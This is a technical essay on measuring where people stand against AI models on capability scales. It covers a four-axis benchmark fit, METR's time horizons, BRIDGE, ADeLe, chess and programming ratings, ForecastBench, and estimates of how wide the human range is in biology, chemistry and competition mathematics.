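| Axis | Main benchmarks | Human tiers with scores on them | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Average Humans, alone and in committees, and Skilled Generalists | The best models are probably above Average Humans and about level with Skilled Generalists, but below experts |
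| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA science sections, FrontierMath | Skilled Generalists, Domain Experts and committees of Domain Experts | The best models are probably above every tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | None | The best models are reaching Skilled Generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, AI2's ARC, BoolQ | Average Humans | People are above the models |

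The science axis has the most direct human evidence. The best model scores beat those of Domain Experts by 81% to 43% on WMDP Chemistry, 87.5% to 60.5% on WMDP Biology and 95% to 81% on GPQA Diamond. The Lab gives probabilities of 85% to 95% that models have passed the human tiers. It thinks these tests mainly measure recall of facts from a whole field, which would favour a model over a specialist in one part of chemistry.

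More strangely, every model since 2023 that the Lab plots on this axis is above the human tiers. In the Lab's one-axis analysis in March, the best models didn't pass the Domain Expert until 2025. The weighted sum may be the reason, because the program can credit part of the experts' 81% on GPQA Diamond to their high position in fluid intelligence, which leaves less for scientific knowledge to explain.

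That high position in fluid intelligence is doubtful because Domain Experts, their committees and Top Performers have no scores on any of the three main puzzle benchmarks. Their other tests may depend slightly on the same skill, but much of the evidence for Domain Experts is the rule that they are at least as good as Skilled Generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI. As on the single axis, this rule alone can create a gap that makes experts appear to lead.

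The human evidence is even thinner for Agentic Capabilities, because the table has no human scores on the three benchmarks that define this axis. The closest result is probably the 72% that computer science students, who are in the Skilled Generalist tier, scored on OSWorld. The human order requires Domain Experts to be at least as good as these students at agentic work. That assumption could easily be false, since most of the Domain Experts in the data are biologists and chemists.

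The human lead on Legacy QA is weak evidence about current models. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define this axis have no results for models released after mid-2024, and most of the last models tested already scored around 90%. The positions of newer models on this axis come from the assumption that each release improves on the one before. The Lab therefore leaves the axis out of its forecasts and suggests running the old tests on current models.

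Placing human tiers precisely on several axes would take far more data than any of them has. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimates several factors from 5,055 models' complete answers to 858 questions. It reports ranges of plausible ranks for the five top-scoring models on each factor. Every range includes first place, and many cover dozens or hundreds of positions. These ranges have to hold for all the models at once, which makes them wide, but they are based on 858 answers per model, while the Lab's human tiers have only 1 to 13 benchmark scores each.

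### Ten runs with two answers

The Lab ran the final version ten times from different starting points. All ten runs found the same four axes, but six put the human tiers in one set of positions and four in another. Both sets fit the scores equally well.

Averaged over the nine tiers, people are 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities in the minority runs than in the majority runs, 1.6 units higher on Legacy QA, 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence, and almost unchanged on science. The Lab uses an AI model's position in its forecasts only if the standard deviation is below about 0.33 units, unless the model is an especially important release. The 2.7-unit disagreement is about eight times that limit.

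The majority and minority runs also lead to different conclusions. In the majority runs, the best models have probably passed the Average Human in fluid intelligence, while in the minority runs they are still behind. On the agentic axis, the best models are only reaching the Skilled Generalist in the majority runs, but are close to passing every human tier in the minority runs. The forecast dates for models overtaking people differ by a few months to several years.

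Both answers can fit because one skill can make up for another. On a benchmark with a weight of 0.6 for agentic skill and 1 for Legacy QA, lowering a group by 2.7 units on the agentic axis takes 1.6 off the weighted sum. Raising the group by 1.6 units on the Legacy QA axis adds the same amount back, so the expected score doesn't change. Only a benchmark that depends almost entirely on agentic skill could separate the two answers, and people have no scores on benchmarks of that kind.

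If a run gets stuck near one solution, where it ends up depends partly on where it started, so six runs out of ten agreeing does not mean the majority answer has a 60% probability of being right. The Lab's headline results use only the six majority runs, so their intervals leave out the main source of uncertainty about people.

A single axis hides this problem because it gives each group one position for all its scores. The Lab's one-axis fit had no competing solutions, but that stability came from a stronger assumption. Forty more human scores on puzzles and agentic tasks would probably help place people more than any further change to the statistics.

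### Distances on different axes

A single axis has an arbitrary unit, but every field shares it. When there are four axes, each has its own arbitrary unit, because an analyst can stretch each axis separately without changing any expected score. If people span 2 units in science and 1 unit in fluid intelligence, they don't necessarily differ twice as much in science.

Analysts often choose units that give test-takers the same spread on every axis. But nearly all the test-takers are AI models, so these units would measure the human range relative to the spread among models. Adding weak models to the table could widen that spread and make people look more alike.

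Epoch AI matches its separate indices for mathematics and software to its general index so that they don't use unrelated units. This makes every index rise at the same overall pace. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the indices therefore can't show whether mathematics or software has improved faster over the long term.

The axes themselves can also change without affecting the predictions. In the example with visual puzzles and chemistry, each test depended on one skill. An analyst could instead say that the chemistry test depends equally on puzzle skill and on a second skill, with a weight of 0.5 for each. The second skill then has to take different values to produce the same scores:

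| | Puzzle skill | Second skill, if chemistry depends on it alone | Second skill, if chemistry also depends on puzzle skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Models | −1.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Distance | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10.8 |

For people, the second version gives 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × (−5.0) = −1.4, the same logit as before. Neither version has a negative weight, so the Lab's rule about weights wouldn't exclude the second. Yet the distance between people and models is three times as large in the second version. Which version a Bayesian program selects depends partly on its starting assumptions about how widely skills vary.

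Naming the axes also takes judgment. Burnell and colleagues call the interpretation of factors "inherently somewhat subjective". The benchmarks behind the Lab's Fluid Intelligence axis are all visual puzzles, and the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that current models are particularly weak at visual perception. "Visual puzzles" would describe the axis just as well. Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems of any kind, so the Lab's name makes the human lead sound broader than the tests support.

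Measuring human ranges in years of AI progress avoids the problem of units here too, but it works only if people's positions are settled. They aren't settled on the agentic axis, where the majority and minority runs would match the same group of people to very different models.

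## Can the scale be built from human performance instead?

For most of the scales so far, analysts estimated difficulty mainly from AI models' results and then added people, often with only a few scores per group. They can instead derive the unit from human performance and then place models on the scale. Researchers have based such units on the spread of ability in a crowd, the time people take to do a task, the share of the population that can do it, and contest results. Only narrow tests and contests show clearly where people stand. The broader scales describe tasks in human terms but contain few measurements of how people differ.

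### Difficulties estimated from a crowd

Lalor, Wu and Yu believed their 2016 paper, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, was the first to use the method to compare language software with a human population. Their test shows two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 90 easier pairs, on which all five earlier annotators had agreed, and 90 harder pairs, on which four of the five had. A thousand crowd workers answered each set, and 983 passed the attention checks on the easier set and 976 on the harder one.

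The researchers fitted an item response model to these answers, setting the workers' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A position of 1.2 is therefore 1.2 standard deviations above the average worker. Each of the three possible answers turned out to involve a separate ability, so each needed its own scale. The researchers dropped unsuitable items, such as those that barely separated strong workers from weak ones, and kept 124 of the 180. They could not fit a usable scale to the harder pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

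They then gave the remaining items to a neural network trained for this task:

| Correct answer | Set | Network's accuracy | Network's position | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Easier | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45th |
| Contradicts | Easier | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94th |
| Contradicts | Harder | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96th |
| Neither | Easier | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66th |
| Neither | Harder | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67th |

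The accuracy figures come from a larger collection of similar pairs. Accuracy was lower on the harder sets, but the network's position hardly changed, as it should on a good scale. The network's position was lowest where its accuracy was highest, because people found those items very easy. According to the published difficulties and slopes, an average worker had at least an 81% chance of answering each one correctly.

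This scale shows where a whole population stands, not just its average. If abilities follow a normal distribution, 90% of workers are between −1.64 and 1.64. But that range would be the same for any test scaled this way, because the unit is the standard deviation of the workers' abilities. So such scales can't show whether people differ more in one field than another.

The population was also narrow, consisting of crowd workers in the United States with approval ratings above 97%, and no group of experts took the test. The correct answers were sometimes debatable, since no answer got two-thirds of the workers' votes on 28% of the original pairs.

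Measurement invariance is still a problem, but it now affects the network's position instead of the people's. The item difficulties are right for crowd workers because they were estimated from crowd workers' answers. If different items are hard for the network, its percentile depends on which items are in the test. Current models would probably get nearly all 124 items right, which would show only that they are better than most crowd workers at an easy task.

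### Measuring difficulty in working time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. The model may finish much faster than the expert.

For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time a task takes and h for the model's horizon, the curve is:

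P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the two-parameter model again, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, but the slope β now varies by AI model instead of by item. METR doesn't estimate difficulties from models' scores, so it can fit each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the estimates for the others, whereas any refit of the Epoch index can change every score.

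The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. METR (2026) calculates the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon, h, is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when the slope, β, is 1, but 45 minutes when the slope is 0.5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model completed so many of the tasks that few were left to measure its limits.

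In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The long tasks also have the weakest human data. METR (2026) reports that 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those, with estimates for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

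Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were a perfect guide, GPT-5 would have succeeded on about half its attempts at each of these tasks.

### The people METR timed

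For most tasks, METR pays several people to make an attempt and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the AI model and don't know the project beforehand.

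A model's time horizon depends a lot on how well the people being timed know the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone who knew the project would probably be faster. If such people needed only a quarter of the time, GPT-5's horizon measured by their times would be 34 minutes instead of 2 hours and 17 minutes, for the same model and tasks.

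*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much the choice of people could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between baseliners would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average also leaves out people who failed, and counting their attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone timed had taken twice as long, all the horizons would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

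METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the pace too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data. Suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks. The one-hour group would then need 16 hours for the long tasks. On that group's times, a model that went from a one-hour to an eight-hour horizon in 18 months would have made four doublings instead of three, so its doubling time would be four and a half months instead of six.

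A person's horizon on this scale has no obvious value without a time limit, because an expert can keep working. If half the experts need longer than a task's typical time, an average expert with a two-hour limit finishes about half of the two-hour tasks, so their horizon is about two hours. With an eight-hour limit, it would be about eight hours.

Suppose novices need three times as long as experts. With a two-hour limit, their horizon is 40 minutes, and with an eight-hour limit it is 2 hours and 40 minutes. The experts' horizon is three times as long in both cases, so a human range on this scale is a ratio of working speeds. That ratio makes sense only for tasks that novices can eventually finish. Many novices would never finish an advanced machine-learning task, and METR's baseliners include no novices, so its baselines don't measure how often that happens.

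### Connecting time to the capability index

Ho and colleagues' formula for turning capability into a time horizon also works in reverse. With capability C in Rosetta units:

C = (ln(horizon in minutes) + 4.58) / 3.69

They fitted this line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough shared models was 62%. Ho and colleagues found 97% for FrontierMath, but from only about ten models.

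By this formula, doubling the horizon takes 0.19 Rosetta units, or about 4.5 index points. The factor of 2.3 between baseliners therefore equals about 5 index points, or five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. METR's 16-hour limit corresponds to about 161 on the index, roughly where the best models stood in the spring of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would have a horizon of about 125 hours, or three working weeks, but METR's current tasks can't test that.

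As we saw earlier, the same conversion gives implausibly short horizons for people.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, connected time to capability task by task. They fitted the two-parameter model to successes and failures from several benchmarks, with results for about half of all the possible pairs of model and task. Human times played no part in this step. They then compared the difficulties with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks:

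ln(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line fits well, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. Its R² of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for models. In the school tests discussed earlier, the correlation between students' success and models' confidence was at most 0.56 on the best-matching questions.

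This is the best evidence so far that technical tasks have a similar order of difficulty for people and models. However, the tasks range from single computer actions to projects lasting many hours, and almost any measure of difficulty would separate those extremes. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. Outside that range, the relationship was close to linear.

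Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this scale, a novice who takes ten times as long as an expert is always the same distance behind, but the corresponding gap in model capability could be small or large, depending on which tasks the novice and expert do.

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict how long people would take on benchmarks where nobody had been timed. They tested their method on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges, using only challenges that at least one model had solved. The predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of these challenges, but the R² was only 0.45. Both figures can be true if most of the challenges took similar times, because the estimates can then be close without ranking the challenges well.

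BRIDGE also compared its predictions with the rough time categories that people had assigned to 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The typical prediction rose with each longer category. BRIDGE's predictions were better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave from the task descriptions.

The choice of people matters here too. The Cybench times are the times until someone first solved each challenge in a competition, whereas METR averages the times of everyone who succeeded. The fastest of many competitors should easily beat that average, so accurate predictions of METR-style times should be longer than the Cybench times. The close match may mean two differences cancelled out.

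By this method, the best models of 2025 had horizons of about two hours, and horizons doubled about every six months. To check the effect of missing results, Liu and colleagues removed half of the remaining results at random. The new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

BRIDGE converts task difficulties into human hours, but those difficulties still come from models. An analyst who used them to place novices and experts would therefore still have to assume measurement invariance, as on the Epoch index.

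### Levels based on how many people could succeed

The time horizon covers mainly software work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to cover far more with a system called ADeLe. Their work has since appeared in Nature, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. The system rates what each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. Level 0 means a question doesn't need the ability, and the top level is 5 or more.

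Written rubrics define the levels, and GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86). A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The researchers estimate it using only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. This figure doesn't depend on how other models performed, so it stays the same when new models come out.

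The levels are supposed to mean the same thing in every field because they are based on how few people would succeed. For knowledge, the researchers started from school and university levels and from statistics on how many people reach them. They judged that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They adopted this as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales. By that rule, about one person in 2,000 could answer natural-science questions at Llama's level of 4.3.

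Nobody checked this by giving the questions to people. The paper also gives a stricter definition: at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people must include someone who answers correctly. At level 4, that is about one person in 3,300 instead of one in a thousand. The numbers are best read as descriptions of the levels, not as measured percentiles.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compared the levels with real test results. They used published success rates for individual questions from international school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. None of these samples represents the whole world, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how many of the world's people would answer each question correctly. They told the models to allow for age, schooling, language and forgetting.

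To check such estimates, the researchers gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, a set of reasoning questions. The models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's rate as the prediction.

The adjustment worked badly on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The models' predictions were off by 12 to 16 points on average and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. Estimating success rates for the whole world requires extrapolating much further, with no true rates to check against.

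If the rule of thumb were right, each extra level would make success ten times rarer on every scale. Romero and colleagues got very different factors:

| Demand | Factor per level | Effect of three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much there is to read and do) | 32 | about 33,000 times rarer |
| Attention | 17 | about 4,900 times rarer |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 300 times rarer |
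| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times rarer |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | hardly rarer |

Moving up three levels in knowledge therefore increases rarity much less than moving up three levels in attention. The comprehension levels barely separate people. On the social understanding scale, people seemed to find higher levels slightly easier, probably because levels 3 and 4 had so few questions.

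Corrected factors would make the scales comparable in one sense, since a given level would be equally rare in every field. But because rarity would define the levels, the distance from a typical person to the best in a thousand would be nearly the same in every field, as it is when the crowd's standard deviation is the unit. An analyst could say that a model matches the top 1% of people at one skill and the top 10% at another, but couldn't say which skill people differ in more.

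Each scale is also least certain at the top. School tests are meant for whole populations, so they presumably contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer. The positions of top experts would depend mostly on extrapolating from easier questions.

### Ratings from contests

Contests can measure the best performers directly, because people and programs compete against each other or on the same problems. In chess, the expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a point, is:

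expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R is a player's rating. This is the Rasch model with a different unit, in which one logit equals about 174 rating points. The opponent serves as the item, and the opponent's rating is its difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that chess puzzles have ratings too, so a puzzle can also serve as an item.

The chess federation FIDE rates players from 1,400 upwards, and grandmasters need 2,500. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. That is almost 1,500 points, or 8.5 logits, above the bottom of the list. A player rated 1,400 would expect to score about one point in 5,000 games against Carlsen at that rating. Beginners are lower still, but many of them play only online, where ratings use a different scale.

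Chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s gained roughly 50 to 70 rating points each time their computing speed doubled. At that rate, going from 1,400 to Carlsen's rating would take 21 to 30 doublings, or a speed increase of six to nine orders of magnitude. These figures cover computing during the game, so they aren't comparable with the training compute in earlier sections. The gain per doubling also shrinks at higher levels, and programmers improved their methods at the same time.

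Linking the ratings of people and programs is now also a problem in chess. Programs once played people regularly, but they have become so strong that the two rarely meet in serious games. The best programs have ratings above 3,500 on lists based on games between programs. Those lists reliably show which program is stronger, but estimates of how far programs are ahead of people depend on old or indirect links between the two sets of ratings.

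Codeforces, a website for programming contests, uses a similar formula. Contestants solve the same new problems within a time limit, and those who finish above higher-rated contestants gain points. In February 2025, OpenAI used simulated contests to estimate ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3, which put o3 above 99.8% of contestants. The strongest human contestant had reached about 4,000. Newer models are much stronger than these three.

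Programming contests also have a ceiling. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set for the world finals of the main university competition, one more than the best human team. Because it solved every problem, its score doesn't show how far ahead of the human teams it was.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models for the probability of future events. Nobody can have memorised the answers, which removes one reason a question might be unfairly easy for a model. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

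Some events are much harder to predict than others, so the institute adjusts for difficulty by assuming:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect

This method links forecasters who answered different questions, as item response theory does, but it uses a simple sum instead of an S-shaped curve. In October 2025, the institute reported an adjusted score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models were already ahead of the general public. Stronger models have come out since, so the order may have changed.

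Here a weak and a strong human group answered the same questions, which is rare in the benchmark data. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and later models answered later questions, so comparing those models with the human groups depends on estimates of how hard the two sets of questions were.

### Which problems do human units solve?

The earlier scales had too few human scores, took their difficulties from models, and ran into trouble when a group scored close to 100%. Each human-based scale solves some of these problems:

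| Scale | Evidence about people | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-calibrated test | About 1,000 answer sheets per set | Difficulties come from people | No expert group; too easy for strong models |
| Time horizon | Times of skilled professionals | New models don't move old ones | No novices; few measured times for long tasks |
| BRIDGE | METR's times | New benchmarks need no human timing | Difficulties come from models |
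| ADeLe | Estimated shares of the world's population | Covers many abilities; new models don't move old ones | High levels are mostly extrapolated |
| Chess ratings | A very large number of games | Dense links between people, from amateurs to champions | One skill; few recent games between people and programs |
| Programming ratings | Regular contests on shared problems | Many people, all taking the same tests | Volunteers only; perfect scores |
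| ForecastBench | The public and superforecasters on shared questions | Both groups took the same test; no memorised answers | Human forecasts are older than the newest models |

None of them fully answers the objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that equal distances on a scale may not be equal differences in ability. But distances in hours or rating points at least have a meaning outside the statistical model, since hours give a ratio of working times and rating points give the odds of winning.

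METR's tasks already have human completion times and results from many models, so they would suit the test proposed earlier, in which novices, experts and models all attempt the same items. The people would all need the same time limit, and researchers would have to record failures as well as successes. The long tasks would be expensive, though. If 20 novices, 20 ordinary professionals and 20 leading specialists each attempted ten eight-hour tasks, the study would take up to 4,800 hours of work.

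## How wide is the human range in different fields?

In the existing data, the human range differs most clearly between academic knowledge and visual puzzles. Crowd workers and experts are about 35 points apart on the Epoch index in academic knowledge, while crowd workers and science and engineering graduates are about 13 points apart on visual puzzles. Chemistry probably also has a wider range than biology. Most other comparisons depend on which people took the test, or on slopes that nobody seems to have published.

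### The range on the general scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put the Average Human at 0.55 and the Domain Expert at 2.54, a difference of 1.99 units. Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.168 for Meta's models, so with fixed training methods, going from the lower position to the higher one takes exp(1.99 / 0.168), or about 140,000, times more training compute. The best models gained 0.55 units each year, and at that rate the same increase would take about 3.6 years.

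| From | To | Distance | Orders of magnitude of compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Skilled Generalist | 0.99 | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.6) | 1.8 |
| Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert | 1.00 | 2.6 (2.2 to 3.6) | 1.8 |
| Average Human | Domain Expert | 1.99 | 5.1 (4.3 to 7.2) | 3.6 |
| Domain Expert | Committee of Domain Experts | 0.43 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.6) | 0.8 |
| Domain Expert | Top Performer | 1.99 | 5.1 (4.3 to 7.2) | 3.6 |

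The ranges in brackets use the highest and lowest slopes among Meta's three model families. They don't include error in the human positions, which could be just as large. In the earlier GPQA Diamond example, switching from one group of experts to the other moved the Domain Expert by 0.31 units, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

Over 3.6 years, better training methods would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 600-fold. The first model to reach the Domain Expert would then need about 230 times as much compute as the first to reach the Average Human, instead of 140,000 times.

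The human positions come from the Lab's refit, while the compute slope and the yearly rate come from the original paper. The units of the two versions match only roughly, and one Lab unit could be as small as three-quarters of an original unit. If so, going from the Average Human to the Domain Expert would take about 4 orders of magnitude more compute, or 2.8 years. The Lab's own dates for when models passed these levels, late 2022 for the Average Human and 2025 for the Domain Expert, fit this shorter estimate better.

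In the table, the Domain Expert is as far below the Top Performer as above the Average Human. This spacing isn't very informative, because the Top Performer's position depends mainly on one champion at locating photographs. The general scale also doesn't show the range within any field, because its tiers combine people who took tests in different subjects. To compare fields, we need two groups who took the same test.

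### Biology and chemistry

When two groups take the same test, its difficulty cancels out, and the human range is:

width = (logit of the higher score − logit of the lower score) / slope

Scores on a multiple-choice test must first be corrected for guessing. A score p becomes (p − g) / (1 − g), where g is the score expected from random guessing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes the same correction for the scores in the index.

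The Lab's September table has suitable pairs of scores for biology and chemistry. Each pair has one score from people with PhDs in the subject and one from people with PhDs in something else. The scores are listed under GPQA Main, which has more questions than GPQA Diamond.

| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Score of PhDs in other subjects | 43% | 31% |
| Score of PhDs in the subject | 66.7% | 72% |
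| Lower score after correction | 24% | 8% |
| Higher score after correction | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| Width in logits | 1.4 | 3.0 |

By this measure, the range in chemistry is about twice as wide as in biology. Most of the difference comes from people without training in the subject, who are 1.3 logits lower in chemistry than in biology. The chemists are only 0.3 logits above the biologists. Educated outsiders can apparently work out or look up more of the biology answers.

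The outsiders' 31% in chemistry is the least reliable number here because it is so close to the 25% expected from guessing. If they had scored 35%, the range in chemistry would shrink from 3.0 to 2.4 logits, and if they had scored 28%, it would grow to 3.7. If each of the four scores came from 200 independent answers, the standard error would be about 0.3 logits for the biology range and 0.6 for the chemistry range. The 1.6-logit difference between the two ranges would then have a standard error of 0.7, so it would probably not be due to chance alone.

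Faulty questions can distort the other end of the scale. When a known share of a benchmark's questions have errors, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers. The Committee of Domain Experts scored 35% on FrontierMath. If the problems behind that score had the same share of errors, rescaling would raise it to 61%, moving the Committee up by 1.1 logits without any change in the mathematicians' ability.

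### Why GPQA Diamond gives no finite range

Evaluators use GPQA Diamond widely, and it has scores from both experts and non-experts. But the non-experts' score of 21.9% is below the guessing floor, so it has no logit and we can't use the test to measure a human range.

The non-experts' low score partly results from how the benchmark's creators chose the questions. They had two experts and three non-experts try each one. A question went into the Diamond set only if the experts agreed with the official answer and at most one non-expert chose it. The creators then calculated the score from the same non-expert answers, after excluding many of the questions that the non-experts got right.

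Suppose three people guess the answers to 64 four-option questions. On average, all three will be wrong on 27 questions, exactly one will be right on another 27, exactly two will be right on 9, and all three will be right on one. The selection rule keeps the first two groups, which contain 54 questions and 162 answers. Only 27 of those answers are right, so the guessers score 17%. A score of 21.9% is therefore better than guessing under this rule. A new group of guessers would score 25% on the same 54 questions.

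Selection also raised the experts' score. The experts who helped choose the questions scored 81.2% on the Diamond set, while those OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%. Other differences between the two groups may have contributed to the gap.

On the full, unfiltered collection of questions, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, a range of 2.1 logits after correcting for guessing. The non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question, so this is the range between specialists and well-educated people with a search engine.

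The Diamond set can't confirm that the range is wider in chemistry than in biology. The Lab lists separate scores for the two subjects, but they are identical, at 22% for outsiders and 83.1% for specialists. Presumably, someone entered the overall scores twice.

### Competition mathematics

Two mathematics tests have both a weaker and a stronger human score. On MATH, the computer science PhD student and the Olympiad medallist are 2.6 logits apart. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest for students in a selective training programme, the average student scored 53% and the best scored 93%, a range of 2.5 logits. Neither test is multiple choice, so the scores need no correction for guessing.

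The close agreement is probably a coincidence. The weaker person on MATH was a PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics, while the weaker group on the OTIS test were keen young mathematicians. The gap between an ordinary adult and the best OTIS student must be much wider than 2.5 logits, but no ordinary adults took the test.

We can estimate the slope of the OTIS test from scores that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index. Nine entries within one point of 130 averaged 13%, and twelve entries within one point of 140 averaged 69%. That is an increase of 2.67 logits over 10.2 index points, or 0.26 logits per point. The human range of 2.5 logits therefore spans about 9 index points. The average student would be at 137 and the best student at 147.

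The best student may be higher than that. The estimated logistic curve predicts a score of 97% for GPT-5, which is at 150, but GPT-5 scored 87% at its medium setting and 91% at its high setting. The curve seems to rise too steeply near the top of this test, where the best people score. The best student scored 93%, higher than GPT-5 at either setting. If the student belongs above GPT-5, the range is at least 12 points instead of 9.

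The same data can also be used to measure the range by how long models take to cross it, which doesn't depend on the curve. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 47% in September 2024, slightly below the average student, and o1 scored 73% that December. In August 2025, GPT-5 was still two percentage points below the best student. Models therefore needed more than eight months to get from the average student's score in this programme to the best student's.

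### Index points, compute and years

To convert the other ranges into index points, we need the slopes of their benchmarks. Epoch AI gives 0.21 per point for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML as examples, but doesn't list slopes for GPQA or MATH there. For those tests, we can only estimate the range by assuming slopes as steep as ARC-AGI's or as shallow as WeirdML's.

Judging by MMLU, crowd workers would be at roughly 94 on the index and experts at roughly 130. LLaMA-7B scored 36% on MMLU and GPT-4 about 86%, a gap of 3.2 logits after correcting for guessing. Epoch AI puts these models at 96 and 126 on the index, so each index point corresponds to about 0.11 logits.

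The table converts index points using the earlier rates of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute and 14 points a year.

| Test | Lower and higher group | Width in logits | Slope per index point | Index points | Orders of magnitude of compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA biology | PhDs in other subjects, biologists | 1.4 | 0.08 to 0.21 (assumed) | 7 to 17 | 0.7 to 1.9 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
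| GPQA chemistry | PhDs in other subjects, chemists | 3.0 | 0.08 to 0.21 (assumed) | 14 to 37 | 1.6 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| MATH | One PhD student, one Olympiad medallist | 2.6 | 0.08 to 0.21 (assumed) | 12 to 33 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Average student, best student | 2.5 | 0.26 (estimated) | 9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| ARC-AGI | Crowd workers, science and engineering graduates | 2.7 | 0.21 (published) | 13 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
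| MMLU | Crowd workers, estimated experts | 3.8 | 0.11 (estimated) | 35 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The width of the human range in index points depends as much on the benchmark's slope as on the human scores. The human ranges on MATH, the OTIS test and ARC-AGI are almost the same in logits, but if MATH has a shallow slope, its range in index points is more than twice as wide as the other two.

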